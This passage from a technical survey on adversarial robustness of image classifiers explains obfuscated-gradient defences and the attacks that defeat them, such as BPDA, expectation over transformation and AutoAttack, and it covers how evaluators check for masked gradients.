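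With photographs, by contrast, rounding barely weakens the attack if the loss is nearly linear over thousands of pixels. Suppose the steps are 0.1 wide and the pixel values are spread evenly within them. With a budget of 0.031, an attacker can raise a rounded value only if the pixel is within 0.031 of the next step, which is true of 31% of pixels. Each of those pixels rises by a full 0.1, so the average change is $0.31 \times 0.1 = 0.031$, the same as the budget. For a budget $\varepsilon$ and steps of width $w$, the average is $(\varepsilon/w) \times w = \varepsilon$. Rounding cancels most of the single-pixel changes but enlarges the rest enough to keep the average the same.

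Some designers put the discrete steps inside the network. *Attacking Binarized Neural Networks* (Galloway, Taylor and Moussa, 2017) covers networks whose weights and activations are all $+1$ or $-1$. These networks need less memory and run faster, and Galloway and colleagues proposed that they are also robust to some attacks.

### Three kinds of obfuscated gradient

Athalye and colleagues sorted defences by what goes wrong with the gradient:

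- **Shattered gradients** do not exist or are incorrect, because of a non-differentiable step or numerical errors.
- **Stochastic gradients** change from one computation to the next, because the defence randomises the network or its input.
- **Vanishing or exploding gradients** come from very long computations, such as a defence that runs an optimisation loop on each image before classifying it.

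They developed a way around each. For shattered gradients it is backward pass differentiable approximation, BPDA. Computing a gradient takes a forward pass, which produces the output layer by layer, and a backward pass, which multiplies the layers' derivatives together from the output back to the input. A single layer with a zero derivative makes the whole product zero. BPDA leaves the forward pass alone and repairs the backward one:

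1. Choose a differentiable function $s$ that is close to the non-differentiable layer $h$.
2. Run the forward pass with the real layer $h$.
3. Run the backward pass with the derivative of $s$ wherever the derivative of $h$ should appear.
4. Take an attack step along the resulting gradient, then repeat.

If $h$ cleans up the image before classification, its output has to resemble its input, so the simplest choice is $s(x) = x$, with a derivative of 1. Writing $\ell(z)$ for the loss when the network receives $z$, the approximation is

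$$\nabla_x\, \ell(h(x)) \;\approx\; \nabla_z\, \ell(z)\Big|_{z = h(x)} .$$

The attacker computes the network's gradient at the processed image and applies it to the unprocessed one. Researchers already used this technique, called the straight-through estimator, to train networks with discrete parts.

As before, the staircase model rounds up to the next tenth and gives a wrong label above 0.55. The pixel is at 0.42, and the attack has a budget of 0.15 and takes signed steps of 0.05. The network's loss is $\ell(z) = z^2$, with slope $2z$.

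| Step | Pixel | Network receives | True gradient | BPDA gradient | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.42 | 0.5 | 0 | 1.0 | correct |
| 1 | 0.47 | 0.5 | 0 | 1.0 | correct |
| 2 | 0.52 | 0.6 | 0 | 1.2 | wrong |

The first step doesn't change the output, but the attacker keeps the unrounded value, so the steps add up. This is one reason BPDA may need more iterations than an ordinary attack.

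BPDA can also fail, so a model that withstands it may still be vulnerable. Suppose instead that 0.3 is the only rounded value within reach that gets the wrong label, and that the network's loss has a small peak between 0.5 and 0.6. The slope is positive at 0.5 and negative at 0.6, so the attack alternates between 0.47 and 0.52 and never tries 0.3.

Dropping the rounding from both passes can make an attack fail, because it then targets the smooth model instead of the real one. In the second example, the attack would settle on the peak at around 0.55, which the real model rounds to 0.6 and labels correctly. Athalye and colleagues found that replacing the layer in both passes was many times less effective against one defence and completely ineffective against another.

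### Random and very long computations

Against a randomised defence, the attacker can target the average loss over the random choices $t$. The gradient of an average is the average of the gradients,

$$\nabla_x\, \mathbb{E}_t\big[\ell(t(x))\big] = \mathbb{E}_t\big[\nabla_x\, \ell(t(x))\big],$$

so a few random samples at each step give a usable estimate. Athalye and colleagues call this expectation over transformation.

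One ImageNet defence resized each image to a random size from 299 to 330 pixels and placed it at a random position in a 331-pixel frame, which allows about 12,500 combinations. The strongest attack its designers tried left 32.8% accuracy, and they called a stronger attack over more combinations "computationally impossible". An attack that averaged over a sample of the combinations, rather than all of them, reduced accuracy to 0%. Another defence switched off activations at random, and its designers had tested it with only a single gradient step. Averaging ten gradients per step also reduced its accuracy to 0%. An average of ten gradients is still noisy, but its random error is about a third of a single gradient's, and later steps correct some of the rest.

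Attackers can use reparameterisation against defences that run a long iterative loop on the input. Suppose a defence uses an iterative search to move every input to the nearest point on the unit circle before classifying it, and the search is hard to differentiate through. The attacker can write the input as $(\cos z, \sin z)$ and optimise over the angle $z$. These points are already on the circle, so the loop leaves them unchanged and the attacker can ignore it when computing gradients. In general, if $r$ is the defence's loop, the attacker needs a differentiable function $m$ with $r(m(z)) = m(z)$ for every $z$.

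Defense-GAN replaces each image with the closest one that an image-generating network can produce, so an attacker can look for adversarial examples among the generated images. Athalye and colleagues found such examples, which a perfect version of the defence would leave unchanged. In practice, the search for the closest image is imperfect, and it altered the examples enough to spoil the attack. A second attack, with BPDA, succeeded 45% of the time. The remaining protection came from errors in the search rather than from the principle behind the defence. More recent defences use diffusion models for the same kind of clean-up.

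### Nine defences from one conference

Athalye and colleagues tested the nine defences accepted at the 2018 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) that claimed white-box robustness without a proof. The nine include a method for detecting adversarial examples that its designers had not proposed as a defence. The table gives each defence's accuracy under the new attacks, without any added adversarial training. The attack budgets differ, so these accuracies can't be used to rank the defences.

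| Defence | Gradient problem | Data | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | Shattered | CIFAR-10 | 0 |
| Input transformations, such as JPEG compression | Shattered, partly random | ImageNet | 0 |
| Detection from distances to neighbouring inputs | Shattered | CIFAR-10 | 5 |
| Random switching-off of activations | Stochastic | CIFAR-10 | 0 |
| Random resizing and padding | Stochastic | ImageNet | 0 |
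| PixelDefend | Vanishing or exploding | CIFAR-10 | 9 |
| Defense-GAN | Vanishing or exploding | MNIST | 55 |
| PGD adversarial training | None found | CIFAR-10 | 47 |
| Cascade adversarial training | None found | CIFAR-10 | 15 |

Seven of the nine defences relied on obfuscated gradients. The attacks defeated six of these completely and Defense-GAN partly. PixelDefend uses a generative model to move images towards more probable ones, and its claimed accuracy under attack was 46%. High-confidence adversarial examples computed on the classifier alone, ignoring the detector, were enough to get past the detector.

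Athalye and colleagues concluded that PGD adversarial training does not cause obfuscated gradients. Their attacks fooled the model on some images, but its accuracy was consistent with what Mądry and colleagues had claimed, and the original evaluation had already checked for every warning sign on their list. They added that this training was difficult on ImageNet, and that training against a limit on the change to each pixel gives little protection under other measures of distance. Na and colleagues' cascade training also held up to its modest claims, keeping 15% accuracy at about half the usual perturbation limit, where PGD training kept over 70%.

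The sign function in PGD training is part of the attack and is not in the trained model, while a rounding step stays in the model and blocks every later gradient computation.

### Thermometer encoding

Buckman, Roy and colleagues (2018), in *Thermometer Encoding*, had a subtler aim than removing perturbations. Goodfellow was a co-author, and he had long argued that adversarial examples exist because networks are too linear. The encoding was an attempt to break that linearity. It replaces each pixel value $x$ with a list of $l$ zeros and ones:

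$$\tau(x)_k = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } x > k/l,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

With ten levels, a brightness of 0.66 becomes 1111110000, like the column in a thermometer. The network can then give each level its own weight, so it can respond non-linearly to brightness from the first layer.

The encoding has no useful derivative, so Buckman and colleagues designed an attack for it and used that attack in adversarial training. They reported raising the best accuracy on CIFAR-10 under the strongest known white-box attack from 50.00% to 79.16%.

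For BPDA, Athalye and colleagues replaced each step with a ramp:

$$\hat\tau(x)_k = \min(\max(x - k/l,\, 0),\, 1).$$

(Rounding the ramp up gives back the encoding. The paper prints a formula that rounds down, which would turn nearly every entry into zero.) For $x = 0.66$ the first six entries have a derivative of 1 and the other four have a derivative of 0. This is a crude stand-in. If the attacker raises the pixel past 0.7, the seventh entry changes, and that is one of the entries with a derivative of zero. It worked anyway:

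| CIFAR-10 model, budget 0.031 | Designers' attack | BPDA or PGD |
|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | 50% | 0% |
| Thermometer encoding with adversarial training | 80% | 30% |
| PGD adversarial training, no encoding | – | 47% |

The encoding gave no measurable protection without adversarial training, and even with adversarial training the model was less robust than one trained by PGD on ordinary pixels. Athalye and colleagues attribute this to the weak attack used in training, which the model learned to resist without becoming robust to stronger ones. The encoding had hidden the gradient during training as well as from attackers. The original results already contained a sign of this, since examples transferred from another model cut accuracy to 67%, compared with 80% under direct attack.

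### Saturated outputs in defensive distillation

A gradient can also disappear when every part of the model is differentiable, as in defensive distillation, which trains a second network on the probabilities produced by a first. Each network computes a score for each class, called a logit, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities. During training, both networks divide the logits by a constant $T$ before applying softmax, which makes the probabilities less extreme. The finished model skips this division.

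Suppose there are two classes, $T = 50$, and training ends when the logits divided by $T$ are 6 apart. The wrong class then has a probability of about 0.25%. The finished model uses the undivided logits, which are 300 apart, so this probability falls to $e^{-300}$, or about $10^{-130}$. The smallest positive number in 32-bit arithmetic is about $10^{-45}$, so the computer stores the probability as zero. The input gradient is proportional to this probability, so it becomes zero too.

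FGSM uses only the sign of each gradient entry, so it would still work with an entry of $10^{-30}$. It fails only when the entry is exactly zero. The attacker can prevent this by dividing the logits by 50 again, which restores the gradient and leaves every predicted label unchanged.

In early tests, defensive distillation cut the success rate of attacks from 95% to 0.5%. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, then introduced three attacks, one for each of three distance measures, that succeeded on 100% of images with or without distillation.

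### Binarised networks

Galloway and colleagues noticed that some of their binary networks behaved somewhat like distilled ones, and tried to account for this. Gupta and Ajanthan (2020) later traced the apparent robustness of such networks to poor gradient flow in *Improved Gradient based Adversarial Attacks for Quantized Networks*.

Binary weights alone do not make a network discrete in its input. With the weights fixed and ordinary activations, the output still varies continuously with each pixel. Binary activations do create jumps, but training already needs a stand-in derivative for them, which an attacker can use as well. Gupta and Ajanthan therefore looked for vanishing gradients. If the attacker multiplies the logits by a positive number $\beta$, the input gradient is

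$$\nabla_x L = \beta\, J^{\top}\big(p(\beta) - y\big),$$

where $J$ holds the derivatives of the logits with respect to the pixels, $p(\beta)$ the predicted probabilities, and $y$ a 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. If the logits are very large, $p$ is almost equal to $y$ and the gradient vanishes, just as in distillation. A smaller $\beta$ restores it without changing any prediction.

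One of the two rules for choosing $\beta$ keeps the probability of the correct class at or below 99%. With ten classes and logits that span 300, $\beta$ must be at most about $6.8/300 = 0.023$. The table gives accuracies on CIFAR-10 at 8/255.

| Network | PGD | PGD with rescaled logits |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, full precision | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| ResNet-18, binary weights | 27.0 | 0.0 |
| VGG-16, binary weights | 47.3 | 0.0 |
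| ResNet-18, binary weights and activations | 8.6 | 0.0 |
| VGG-16, binary weights and activations | 78.0 | 0.0 |

Twenty random restarts of ordinary PGD were less effective than the rescaling and still left the last network at 59.3%. On ImageNet, where binary networks usually keep full precision in the first and last layers and rescale the layers in between, Gupta and Ajanthan found no masking, and ordinary attacks succeeded completely. Since these networks are binary too, this result fits their explanation well.

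Binary-weight networks trained with PGD kept 39 to 42% accuracy under the rescaled attack, compared with 47% for a full-precision network trained the same way. Binary networks can therefore be robust, but their robustness came from adversarial training, and the binary weights, if anything, reduced it.

### The cost of an attack and the worst-case loss

The worst-case loss depends only on the model's outputs within the budget, not on how long it takes to find the maximum. Athalye and colleagues consider two models equally robust if both have adversarial examples for the same images, even if an attack takes one second on one model and ten on the other. They also object to tests that limit the attacker to fewer than several thousand iterations.

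Making attacks take more work could still help a defender whose attackers have little time or can make only a few queries. But with these defences, most of the extra work is in finding a suitable stand-in. After that, a BPDA step takes about as much computation as a PGD step, and anyone can reuse the code. An attacker may not need a stand-in at all. *Securing LLMs in the Wild* (2026), which covers models that run on phones and other small devices with rounded weights, points out that examples computed on a full-precision copy often transfer to the rounded model.

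The designer of a clean-up step also faces a trade-off. If the step barely changes ordinary images, the network keeps its accuracy, but an attacker can then approximate the step well with the identity function. If the step changes images a lot, it may remove perturbations, but it also removes information that the network needs. Rounding pixel values in images of black-and-white digits avoids this trade-off because the grey levels carry little information. The remaining case for these defences rests mostly on data of this kind, and on whatever value there is in slowing down a casual attacker.

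### Smooth activations help adversarial training

*Smooth Adversarial Training* (Xie, Tan and colleagues, 2020) tested on the ReLU activation whether better gradients strengthen adversarial training, as they might if hidden gradients weaken it. ReLU's kink is a milder defect than rounding, since ReLU has a useful derivative almost everywhere.

They trained a ResNet-50 on ImageNet with a one-step signed attack at 4/255 and tested it with 200-step PGD. In the first experiments the network kept ReLU in every forward pass, and only the derivative in the backward pass came from a smooth curve,

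$$\frac{1}{\alpha}\log(1 + e^{\alpha x}), \qquad \alpha = 10 .$$

This is the same trick as BPDA, used by the defender.

| Smooth derivative used for | No attack | PGD |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 68.8 | 33.0 |
| The training attack | 68.3 | 34.5 |
| The parameter updates | 69.4 | 35.8 |
| Both | 68.9 | 36.9 |

Also using the smooth curve in the forward pass raised accuracy under PGD to 38.7%. SiLU, a smooth activation equal to $x$ times the sigmoid of $x$, raised it to 42.3%, with 69.7% accuracy on clean images. Neither adding a second attack step nor doubling the number of epochs came close to this.

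Masking probably doesn't explain the first gains, because the finished networks in the table all use ReLU and differ only in how they were trained. The SiLU network's accuracy fell from 48.7% under 5 steps of PGD to 42.7% under 50 and then levelled off at 42.3%, but these attacks all rely on gradients. The training attack used the sign function throughout, so the improvement did not require a derivative for that function.

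Replacing ReLU with a smooth activation does not always help. On CIFAR-10, under AutoAttack, some smooth activations gained 0.7 to 2.3 points over ReLU, but SiLU and ELU did clearly worse, even on the training images. Yu, Su and Zhu (2026), in *Why the Maximum Second Derivative of Activations Matters for Adversarial Robustness*, offer a partial explanation. They varied how sharply the activation bends at zero and found that accuracy under AutoAttack peaked when the largest second derivative was between 4 and 10. Sharper bends approach the kink in ReLU, and gentler ones leave the network too close to linear. They found the same pattern for two network sizes, three training methods, and both CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, but ran each setting only once.

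SiLU's largest second derivative is 0.5, far below that range. This is consistent with its poor result on CIFAR-10, but SiLU was the best choice on ImageNet, so the best curvature probably depends on the dataset or the training procedure.

### Discrete steps in recent defences

Designers still use discrete steps, but some now treat the missing gradient as a problem when they evaluate their own defences. *QCLR* (2026) adds a quantisation step to models that recognise human actions from joint positions, and attacks it with BPDA and with a gradient-free method. The gradient-free method always finds an adversarial example eventually, so the paper measures how unnatural the altered movements have to become to fool the model.

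*Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (Wang, 2026) describes a defence that replaces the last stage of an adversarially trained network. The defence assigns each image to the class whose typical features are nearest to the image's own. It computes those typical features from a running average over the training data and an average over the current batch, with the batch grouped by the labels that the network's original classifier predicts. A tiny change to an image can flip its predicted label and abruptly shift the batch average. Wang calls the mechanism "semi-discrete" and acknowledges that it obfuscates gradients.

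Wang attacked two substitutes, the original classifier and a version of the defence with probabilities in place of hard labels, then tested the resulting examples on the defended model. Wang also ran Square Attack, the gradient-free part of AutoAttack, directly on the defence. The defence raised robust accuracy by 0.4 to 5.6 points across the models tested. For the strongest CIFAR-10 model, robust accuracy rose from 74.1% to 76.4%, while accuracy on clean images fell from 93.7% to 91.9%.

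These gains are small given how limited the evaluation was. Wang used a quarter of the CIFAR test images and 40 attack steps instead of the usual 100. With 2,500 images, sampling error alone is about 0.9 points for each accuracy, although testing both models on the same images makes the comparison more precise. Wang also defines the final result as the lowest accuracy under any single attack. If different attacks succeed on different images, the model withstands all of them on a smaller share of images.

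Testing with Square Attack can also overstate a model's robustness. Gupta and Ajanthan's ResNet-18 with binary weights and activations kept 21.5% accuracy under Square Attack, but only 0.03% under PGD with rescaled logits.

Wang's own experiments suggest that the discrete part contributes little robustness. A version that relied only on the batch averages seemed to resist attacks, but adversarial examples computed on the original classifier defeated it. In an ImageNet test, removing the averages over the training data cut the gain from 2.3 points to 0.1.

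## How evaluators test for masked gradients

An attack can only put an upper limit on a model's robust accuracy. If it fools the model on 60% of the test images, robust accuracy is at most 40%, and a better attack might lower that limit. Masked gradients make the limit too high, and the attack's output includes no warning of this. Evaluators therefore look for results that a working attack should not produce, measure the gradients directly, and run attacks that use no gradients.

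### Five warning signs

Athalye and colleagues listed five results that suggest a defence is masking its gradients.

One sign of masked gradients is that one-step attacks beat iterative ones. An iterative attack can refine whatever a single step finds, so if it fools the model less often, it has probably become stuck at a local maximum of the loss. Models that collapse during FGSM training do not show this sign, because PGD, an iterative attack, breaks them easily. Gomes therefore also checks whether a one-step attack does far worse than a strong one. That gap is only a hint of masking, since undefended networks have it too.

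A black-box attack that beats white-box attacks also suggests masked gradients. An attacker with full access to the model can always ignore that access and run the black-box attack, so the best white-box attack cannot be worse. Transferred examples fooled Tramèr and colleagues' ImageNet networks more often than examples made from the networks' own gradients. This check can miss a masked model if the black-box attack is weak, for example because its source network was poorly chosen.

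A third sign of masked gradients is that an attack with no limit on the perturbation still fails on some images. Such an attack could replace a photograph of a dog with one of a cat, so accuracy should fall to 0%. In Gomes's tests, a defence called Adversarial Interpolation kept 4% accuracy against PGD without a limit. A model can pass this check for the wrong reason if the attack starts from a random point, because without a limit that point is just noise.

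Random sampling should not find adversarial examples that gradients miss. Suppose the loss is nearly linear and its gradient has $n$ entries of size $m$. FGSM raises the loss by about $\varepsilon m n$. If the attacker moves each pixel value up or down by $\varepsilon$ at random, most of the contributions cancel, and the loss typically changes by only about $\varepsilon m \sqrt{n}$. For a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 pixel values, FGSM's rise is about 55 times larger than this typical change. Even the best of 100,000 random tries would reach only about 8% of FGSM's rise. If random sampling succeeds where gradients fail, the gradients must be almost useless. If random sampling also fails, that is only weak evidence against masking, because a masked model's adversarial examples can be far too rare to hit by chance.

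The last sign is that a larger budget does not make the attack more successful. Every perturbation allowed under a smaller budget is also allowed under a larger one, so true robust accuracy cannot rise as the budget grows. When Gomes tested a network trained with FGSM at 16/255, its accuracy under FGSM rose from 77.0% at 8/255 to 88.5% at 16/255.

Athalye and colleagues warned that this list might not cover every case of masking, but some later researchers treated it as a complete test. *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022) gives a counterexample. A defence that adds random noise inside the network had passed all five checks, but an attack that averaged the gradients over the noise cut its accuracy from 60.6% to 44.5%, below the 50.9% of the same network without noise.

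### Reading a published set of checks

Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Adversarial Noise for Adversarial Training*, ran all five checks on their own defence. The defence adds a second network that estimates how an attack probably changed the predicted label and uses that estimate to correct the prediction. They trained both networks together on PGD examples with a budget of 8/255. The defence was 82.72% accurate on unperturbed CIFAR-10 images.

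| Check | Attack | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| One step or many | PGD, 1 step | 76.81 |
| | PGD, 40 steps | 44.83 |
| Black-box or white-box | 40-step PGD, transferred from another network | 70.13 |
| No limit | 40-step PGD | 0 |
| Larger budget | 40-step PGD at 16/255 | 26.59 |
| | 40-step PGD at 32/255 | 14.66 |
| | 40-step PGD at 64/255 | 8.12 |

For the random sampling check, they drew 100,000 points around each image on which PGD had failed, and found no adversarial examples.

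The 40-step attack fooled the defence far more often than the single-step attack, as it should if gradients are not masked. But this test was probably too easy to pass. The 40-step attack used steps of 0.007, and if the single step was the same size, it covered less than a quarter of the budget of 0.031. A single FGSM step using the full budget would have been a fairer comparison.

The transferred examples came from an adversarially trained network of the same type, which is a sensible source. They left 70.13% accuracy, so the attacker without access did much worse than the one with access. Removing the limit took accuracy to zero. (The printed budget for this check is 255/25, presumably a misprint for 255/255, the full range of a pixel value.)

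Accuracy also fell each time the budget doubled. The defence kept 59% of its robust accuracy when the budget rose from 8/255 to 16/255. This decline looks normal compared with Gomes's tests over the same range, in which a well-studied robust network by Carmon and colleagues kept 56% and Feature Scatter, a defence that showed signs of masking, kept 91%.

If the transferred examples had left 30% accuracy instead of 70.13%, with every other figure unchanged, they would have fooled the defence on 70% of images, compared with 55.17% for direct PGD. PGD would then have missed adversarial examples for at least 14.83% of the images. The true robust accuracy would be at most 30%, so this result alone would show that the 44.83% measured with direct PGD was too high.

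Zhou and colleagues concluded that their defence does not mask gradients, but another of their results is harder to explain. Under Carlini and Wagner's attack, which searches for short perturbations, an ordinary PGD-trained network had 0.00% accuracy and the new defence 43.17%. The stated limit on the perturbation's overall length was 0.5. PGD perturbations of up to 8/255 per pixel, which can be as long as 1.74, left the ordinary network with 42.38% accuracy, so an attack that stayed within 0.5 would be unlikely to reduce it to zero. The limit was therefore probably not enforced. If so, the defence kept 43% accuracy against a practically unlimited attack, which is one of the five warning signs. Under AutoAttack, its advantage over the ordinary network was only 0.4 percentage points, less than the variation between runs.

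### Measuring the gradients

Gomes wanted a number for the degree of masking, one that would cost less to compute than a strong attack. The candidates included:

- the cosine similarity between the FGSM and PGD perturbations, which is low if the gradient at the original image points away from where PGD ends up;
- the cosine similarity between the perturbations at successive PGD steps, which is low if the attack has to keep changing course;
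- the linearisation error, which compares a class score at the perturbed image with the score that a straight-line forecast from the original image predicts, and divides the difference by the actual score;
- the length of the input gradient.

The table gives the results on CIFAR-10, with a budget of 8/255 where one applies.

| Network | FGSM and PGD | Successive PGD steps | Linearisation error | Gradient length |
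|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.06 | 0.04 | 3.85 | 0.068 |
| PGD training | 0.72 | 0.59 | 0.43 | 0.020 |
| FGSM training, no collapse | 0.70 | 0.56 | 0.30 | 0.024 |
| FGSM training, after collapse | 0.07 | 0.06 | 3.37 | 0.397 |
| Adversarial Interpolation | 0.45 | 0.30 | 2.97 | 0.022 |

The cosines clearly separate the collapsed network from the two robust ones, but not from the undefended one, because they measure how much the loss curves and an undefended network's loss also curves a lot. A low cosine is therefore evidence of masking only when the model also appears to resist attacks. Adversarial Interpolation looks no worse than the two robust networks in the table by gradient length, but both of its cosines are clearly lower. Among the other published defences in the test, only Feature Scatter had cosines about as low.

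Gomes preferred the two cosines but set no threshold for either. The values depend on the type of network, so an evaluator needs a robust network of the same type for comparison.

Gomes also plotted the loss along the gradient's direction. In an undefended network it rose quickly and stayed high, and in a robust one it rose only a little. In a masked network it rose sharply close to the image and then dropped, so a full-sized step overshot the peak. Taking a random step before computing the gradient, as in R+FGSM, tests for the same problem and takes little compute.

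In *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, Durgule (2026) argues that gradient alignment is a poor guide to robustness. Durgule trained two small networks on Fashion-MNIST, a collection of greyscale clothing images, using PGD with a budget of 0.1 for the first and 0.2 for the second. At the start of a PGD attack, the cosine between successive gradients averaged 0.758 for the first network and 0.198 for the second. Yet when Durgule attacked both at 0.2, the second kept 68.24% accuracy and the first kept 8.35%.

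That contrast is less striking than it looks because Durgule measured alignment in attacks at a budget of 0.1, where the two networks were about equally robust (73.0% and 75.3% accuracy). The result is still a good reason not to use a fixed threshold, because it shows that equally robust networks can have very different alignment. Durgule measured robustness only with PGD, so the second network's gradients may have been slightly masked.

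### Finite differences and loss plots

An evaluator can check a computed gradient $g$ by measuring the slope directly. This requires a direction $v$ and a small distance $\eta$:

$$v \cdot g \;\approx\; \frac{L(x+\eta v) - L(x-\eta v)}{2\eta}.$$

The right-hand side is a finite difference. It uses only the model's outputs, so a disagreement suggests that the computed gradient is wrong.

The result depends heavily on the choice of $\eta$. In the staircase model, the network's loss is $z^2$ and the rounding function rounds up to the next tenth. For a pixel at 0.42 with $\eta = 0.01$, both test points round to 0.5, so the finite difference is zero. This matches the computed gradient, and the test misses the masking. With $\eta = 0.1$, the test points round to 0.6 and 0.4, and the finite difference is $(0.36 - 0.16)/0.2 = 1.0$, which reveals the slope that the rounding hides.

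A finite-difference check with a tiny $\eta$ also fails to detect gradients that are correct but misleading. For the rippled loss $1.1 + \delta - 0.06\sin(50\delta)$, the slope at zero is $-2$, and a small finite difference confirms it. With $\eta = 0.5$ the result is about $+1$, and its positive sign gives the direction an attacker should take. $\eta$ should therefore be comparable to the distance the attack moves.

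In *DRIFT*, Guesmi and Shafique (2025) used finite differences to argue that their own defence does not mask gradients. DRIFT puts randomly chosen learned filters in front of an ImageNet classifier and trains them so that their gradients point in different directions. The input gradient had a median length of 1.67, so it was neither vanishing nor exploding. Along random directions of length 1, the computed slope differed from the finite difference by a median of 0.005 to 0.008, depending on $\eta$. Guesmi and Shafique took this small mismatch as a sign that the gradients are informative.

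But the slopes themselves must also have been tiny. At the classifier's usual input size, an image has 150,528 values, and a random direction is almost perpendicular to any given gradient. The typical slope along it is the gradient's length divided by the square root of the number of values:

$$\frac{1.67}{\sqrt{150{,}528}} \approx 0.004 .$$

The mismatch was thus at least as large as the quantity being checked, so predicting a slope of zero every time would probably have been more accurate. Part of the mismatch may come from BPDA, since Guesmi and Shafique replaced the filters' derivatives with that of the identity function.

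Their plot of the loss surface has a similar problem of scale. The surface looks smooth and nearly flat, but the plot extends only $3/255$, or about 0.012, each way along two random directions of length 1. An attack that moves every value by the budget of $4/255$ travels a distance of about 6.1, roughly 500 times as far. Almost any differentiable network would look smooth over such a small region. More useful plots include the direction that an attack takes and cover the whole budget.

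These errors do not show that DRIFT masks its gradients, but another of the paper's experiments gives reason to suspect it. Under PGD with gradients averaged over the filters, one network kept 3.70% accuracy when trained without the terms that push the filters' gradients apart, and 53.78% when trained with them. Making gradients disagree is a direct way to hinder such an attack, even if it removes no adversarial examples.

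### Attacks that use no gradients

SPSA, short for simultaneous perturbation stochastic approximation, turns finite differences into an attack. The attacker draws $k$ random directions $v_j$, each with entries of $+1$ or $-1$, and estimates the gradient as

$$\hat g = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k} \frac{L(x+\eta v_j) - L(x-\eta v_j)}{2\eta}\, v_j .$$

The attacker then moves along the estimate and repeats the process. If $\eta$ is large enough, the test points lie beyond the small steps or ripples that make the true gradient unreliable.

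SPSA's gradient estimate is noisy. For a linear loss with $n$ pixel values and $k$ directions, its cosine with the true gradient is about $1/\sqrt{1 + n/k}$, which is 0.28 for a CIFAR-10 image and 256 directions. SPSA should therefore be weaker than PGD when a model's gradients are useful. In Gomes's tests, the PGD-trained network had 39.0% accuracy under SPSA and 29.5% under PGD. The collapsed FGSM-trained network had 73% accuracy under FGSM but 2% under SPSA.

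Square Attack changes square patches of the image at random, without estimating a gradient. It keeps each change that brings the model closer to a mistake, and uses smaller patches as the search goes on. Changing a whole patch works better than changing scattered pixels because image classifiers respond strongly to local patterns.

Masking can make either attack fail. Adversarial Interpolation had 73% accuracy under SPSA, about the same as under PGD, but AutoAttack reduced it to 39%. A gradient-free attack still has to increase some measure of the loss. If the loss has many local peaks where the model still predicts the correct label, the attack can get stuck on one of them however it chooses its steps.

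### The four attacks in AutoAttack

Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, introduced AutoAttack because evaluators often used PGD with poor settings. AutoAttack needs no tuning for each defence. It counts an image as correctly classified only if all four of its attacks fail on it:

1. A version of PGD that chooses its own step size and maximises the usual cross-entropy loss.
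2. The same version of PGD with a different loss, aimed in turn at each of nine wrong classes.
3. FAB, which uses gradients to look for the smallest perturbation that changes the label.
4. Square Attack, with 5,000 queries per image.

The PGD version starts with steps of $2\varepsilon$, which let it explore the whole box. At set points during its 100 iterations, it checks whether fewer than three quarters of the recent steps raised the loss or the best loss has stopped improving. If either is true, it halves the step size and continues from the best point so far.

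The second loss guards against the saturated outputs that defeated PGD with cross-entropy on distilled and binary networks. Croce and Hein wanted a loss that does not depend on the scale of the class scores, and defined the difference of logits ratio, or DLR. Let $z_y$ be the score of the correct class and $z_{(1)} \ge z_{(2)} \ge z_{(3)}$ the three highest scores. Then

$$\text{DLR} = -\,\frac{z_y - \max_{i \neq y} z_i}{z_{(1)} - z_{(3)}} .$$

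For scores of 9, 6 and 1, with the first class correct, the DLR loss is $-(9-6)/(9-1) = -3/8$. If the designer multiplies every score by 100, both differences grow by the same factor and the loss stays the same. The loss is positive exactly when the model gets the label wrong, so raising it moves the attack towards a mistake. The targeted attack uses a variant with the same properties.

The next table gives CIFAR-10 results for a network by Pang and colleagues, one by Atzmon and colleagues, Adversarial Interpolation, k-winners-take-all, and the PGD-trained network of Mądry and colleagues. K-winners-take-all is a network by Xiao and colleagues that keeps only the largest activations in each layer and sets the rest to zero, which makes its output discontinuous. The perturbation budget is 8/255 or 0.031.

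| Network | No attack | PGD, cross-entropy | PGD, DLR | FAB | Square | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pang | 93.52 | 89.48 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 35.82 | 0.00 |
| Atzmon | 81.30 | 79.67 | 41.16 | 40.73 | 47.99 | 40.22 |
| Adversarial Interpolation | 90.25 | 71.40 | 37.54 | 38.99 | 66.88 | 36.45 |
| K-winners-take-all | 79.28 | 39.99 | 32.34 | 79.28 | 20.44 | 18.50 |
| Mądry | 87.14 | 44.75 | 44.28 | 44.75 | 53.10 | 44.04 |

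In the last row, the three gradient-based attacks agree to within half a point and Square Attack is weaker, which is normal for a model with useful gradients. PGD with cross-entropy was almost useless against the networks of Pang and Atzmon. In Atzmon's case, Croce and Hein found that dividing the scores by a constant restored most of the attack's strength, so saturation was the cause.

Changing the loss and targeting specific classes both helped break Adversarial Interpolation. PGD with the DLR loss but no target class left 49.40% accuracy, and targeting nine wrong classes in turn lowered this to 37.54%. Against k-winners-take-all, Square Attack beat every gradient-based attack, which is one of the five warning signs of masked gradients. RobustBench, a public ranking of robust models, now flags an evaluation as potentially flawed when this happens.

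The size of the difference matters too. On MNIST, Square Attack also beat the gradient-based attacks on eight of nine networks. One of the eight was the PGD-trained network, which had 88.56% accuracy under Square Attack and 90.57% under PGD. A two-point gap suggests that the gradient-based attacks missed some examples, not that the defence depends on masking.

Croce and Hein tested 49 deterministic models with AutoAttack. It gave a lower robust accuracy than the designers had reported for 48 of them, by more than 10 percentage points in 13 cases. Croce and Hein recommended AutoAttack as a minimum test for new defences, not as the strongest possible attack.

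### Finding out why an attack failed

*Indicators of Attack Failure* (Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues, 2021) looks for faults in the attack as it runs. It describes six ways a gradient-based attack can fail, with an automatic check and a remedy for each.

| Failure | What the check detects | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| No usable gradient | The gradient is zero, or computing it causes an error | BPDA, or a fix for the numerical error |
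| Noisy loss | The loss at 100 random points very close to the image differs from the loss at the image by an average of 10% or more | Average over random transformations or perturbations |
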